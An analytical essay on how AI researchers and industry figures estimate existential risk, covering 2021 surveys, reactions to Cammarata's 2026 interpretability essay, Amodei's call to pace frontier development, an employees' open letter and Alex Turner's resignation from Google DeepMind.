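Most respondents to the 2023 survey were not specialists in AI risk. For an earlier survey of specialists, *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett contacted 135 researchers in AI safety and governance in 2021, and 75 replied. Respondents had to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, then estimate how likely each of several scenarios was to have been the cause. The scenarios included takeovers by misaligned systems, a war made worse by AI, and deliberate misuse.

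The researchers disagreed a good deal, and no scenario was a clear favourite, even though many of them worked at organisations that had mainly written about misaligned AI taking over. The question assumed a catastrophe, so the answers show how the researchers divided the risk among its causes, not how likely they thought a catastrophe was.

Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asked about the total risk in a shorter survey the same year. He sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, and 44 answered. He first asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because humanity had not done enough technical safety research, and the median answer was 20 percent. He then asked how likely the same outcome was because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended, and the median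 was 30 percent.

The gap may exist because some respondents expected misalignment to cause a disaster even after enough research, for instance because a developer ignored the results. Some may also have thought that no realistic amount of research would be enough. Neither question covered systems that did exactly what the people deploying them intended. People who work on AI risk and answer a survey about it probably worry more than most. Both surveys also predate ChatGPT.

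### How opinion moved after Cammarata's essay

Cammarata's essay of 15 October 2026 was a rough test of whether good news about interpretability would reduce people's fears. It was much less controlled than a survey, since nobody asked a fixed group the same question before and after the essay was published. Most of the well-known reactions came within days, before the technical paper was out.

Cammarata had changed his mind the most. He had left his earlier research pessimistic, but now expected researchers to solve ambitious interpretability "by the time we need it most, and possibly quite soon". Not Boring's *Weekly Dose of Optimism #215* (2026), a technology newsletter that quotes this post, told readers that AI was probably much less likely to kill everyone. It later narrowed the claim, arguing that if Cammarata is right, the probability of doom "from runaway AI" has fallen sharply.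 The narrower claim does not cover what people might do with AI they control.

At OpenAI, roon thought people might remember the essay as "a major moment in scientific history" and hoped that alignment could now become a normal science. He predicted that Yudkowsky's estimate of the chance of catastrophe would fall, but gave no figure. Dean Ball initially thought this might be one of the most important days in the history of deep learning. He was more cautious in *The Beauty of Something Grown*, where he warned that Cammarata "may well not be right", or might be right about neurons but wrong about the implications. Ball had written in 2024 that neural networks might never be perfectly explainable, so he had become more hopeful, though he was not convinced.

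Many specialists were more reserved. Evžen Wybitul, whose post Mowshowitz quotes, joked that half of his feed was OpenAI employees from outside interpretability treating the essay as "the second coming of Christ", and the other half was interpretability researchers, including Leo Gao, saying it was fine. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, includes two harsher views. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch that made none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety, thought it gave the public an unrealistic picture of the field. He estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of the best models.

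Hilton's figure doesn't directly contradict Cammarata's, because a researcher can label most of a model's neurons and still understand very little of what they do together. There is no agreed unit for measuring understanding, so 0.01 percent is better read as "almost nothing" than as a measurement.

Nanda's earlier views help explain why he did not consider the essay a significant update. In 2025 he told the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours that developers needed a portfolio of methods to become more confident that their systems were safe. He had also become "a big convert to probes", which don't require a researcher to understand individual neurons. His team had turned away from complete reverse-engineering, and *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) explained the change that December. Someone with these views could accept that neurons are cleaner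 than expected and still see little reason to change plans.

Yudkowsky's response matters because roon had made him the test case. According to IBTimes UK, Yudkowsky answered with a parable and did not accept the essay's conclusions. Mowshowitz interprets him as having lowered his estimate slightly, "but not all that much". Mowshowitz gives no figures, but his reading suggests a much smaller change than roon predicted.

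Mowshowitz took a middle position in *AI #191* (2026), an issue of his newsletter. He called the essay excellent news that substantially lowered his estimate of how hard interpretability would be, but he thought the first reactions went too far. He did not conclude that researchers would soon solve interpretability, let alone alignment.

Almost all of this debate was about how readable models are and whether reading them would help with misalignment. Cammarata said the news was not a full solution and that it was still unclear how much combinations of neurons mattered. The specialists' main objections were also technical. They might all have agreed that a government could misuse a well-understood model, but they had no reason to discuss this in response to the essay. Their reactions are therefore useful evidence about how close a technical solution is, but provide very little evidence about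 which risks would remain after one.

The split between enthusiasts and specialists also has more than one explanation. Specialists are better placed to judge the method, but some have built their work on the theory Cammarata rejects, and others, like Nanda, have publicly moved away from the kind of research he favours. Employees of OpenAI, where Cammarata once worked, would benefit if the public came to believe companies could understand and control their models. Investors valued Goodfire at $1.25 billion in February 2026, and the company benefits from good news about interpretability. On the other hand, Cammarata was attacking a theory he had helped popularise, which researchers usually find uncomfortable.

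### Amodei from steering to pacing

Amodei opened his 2025 essay on interpretability by calling the progress of AI "inexorable, driven by forces too powerful to stop". He thought people could still influence the order in which companies built things, the uses they chose and how they introduced the technology to society. "We can't stop the bus, but we can steer it," he wrote, and he saw interpretability as one way to steer.

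On 12 September 2026 he published "We Must Pace the Frontier", calling for a slower pace. He wrote that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, "is starting to happen across the industry". He proposed that companies take in outside evaluators, that the industry coordinate on how fast it advances, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic committed to taking in outside evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed with the call and promised to match that commitment.

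This was a change of emphasis, because in 2025 Amodei had treated the speed of progress as something companies and governments could do little about. But it was less of a reversal than the two titles suggest. In his earlier essay, he had already warned that interpretability might come too late, and proposed that democracies use part of a lead over China to let interpretability catch up. If he came to think that AI was advancing faster than interpretability, the same argument would lead him to ask for more time. The change therefore shows that interpretability's best-known advocate did not think companies could rely on finishing the research in time while developing at full speed, but it doesn't show that he had lost faith in the research.

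Amodei's interests make his request more credible in one way and less credible in another. A slower pace could cost Anthropic revenue shortly before its public share sale, which makes the request more credible. But a limit on the whole industry would also make it harder for rivals to overtake a leading company, and asking for coordination commits Anthropic to little until the others agree. On 29 September, Sarah Heck, the company's head of public policy, used the phrase "You can't do safety from second place". Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast Doom Debates, lists it in his notes to *AI Has Become Profoundly WEIRD, But Is Anyone Noticing?*. The phrase fits Mowshowitz's conclusion that Anthropic will slow down only if the whole industry does.

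### The employees' letter and a resignation

People with less power over the pace of AI development also support slowing it. Shapira reports that more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies have signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Many of them presumably know things about unreleased models that outsiders don't. They also have more to lose by signing than an academic does, because a slowdown could hurt the companies that pay them, although signing may have felt fairly safe when their own chief executives were also calling for pacing.

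The number of signatures does not measure how common this view is. The signers would be 13 percent of a workforce of 10,000 but only 2.6 percent of a workforce of 50,000, and employees who did not sign might disagree, be afraid to sign or never have seen the letter. The signatures also do not show why people signed. One employee may want time to finish interpretability research, while another may think the research is going well but worry about what governments will do with the models.

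Alex Turner's opinions are close to the view that social and institutional risks would remain even if interpretability were solved. Turner, a safety researcher who helped develop steering, resigned from Google DeepMind over its contract with the Pentagon, which he said had no binding restrictions against autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. In Shapira's *Google DeepMind AI Safety Researcher Who Just RESIGNED Says P(Doom) is 25%*, he is more optimistic than Shapira about technical alignment and believes the research is going better than expected. But he evidently doesn't think technical progress makes it safe to ignore how a company's customers will use its models.

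His figure of 25 percent is less informative than his resignation, because people with very different views can give the same number. Suppose two people each put the chance of catastrophe at 25 percent. The first attributes 20 points to misalignment and 5 to misuse, and the second does the opposite. If a breakthrough in interpretability halved the risk from misalignment and changed nothing else, the first person's estimate would fall to 15 percent, but the second's would fall only to 22.5 percent.
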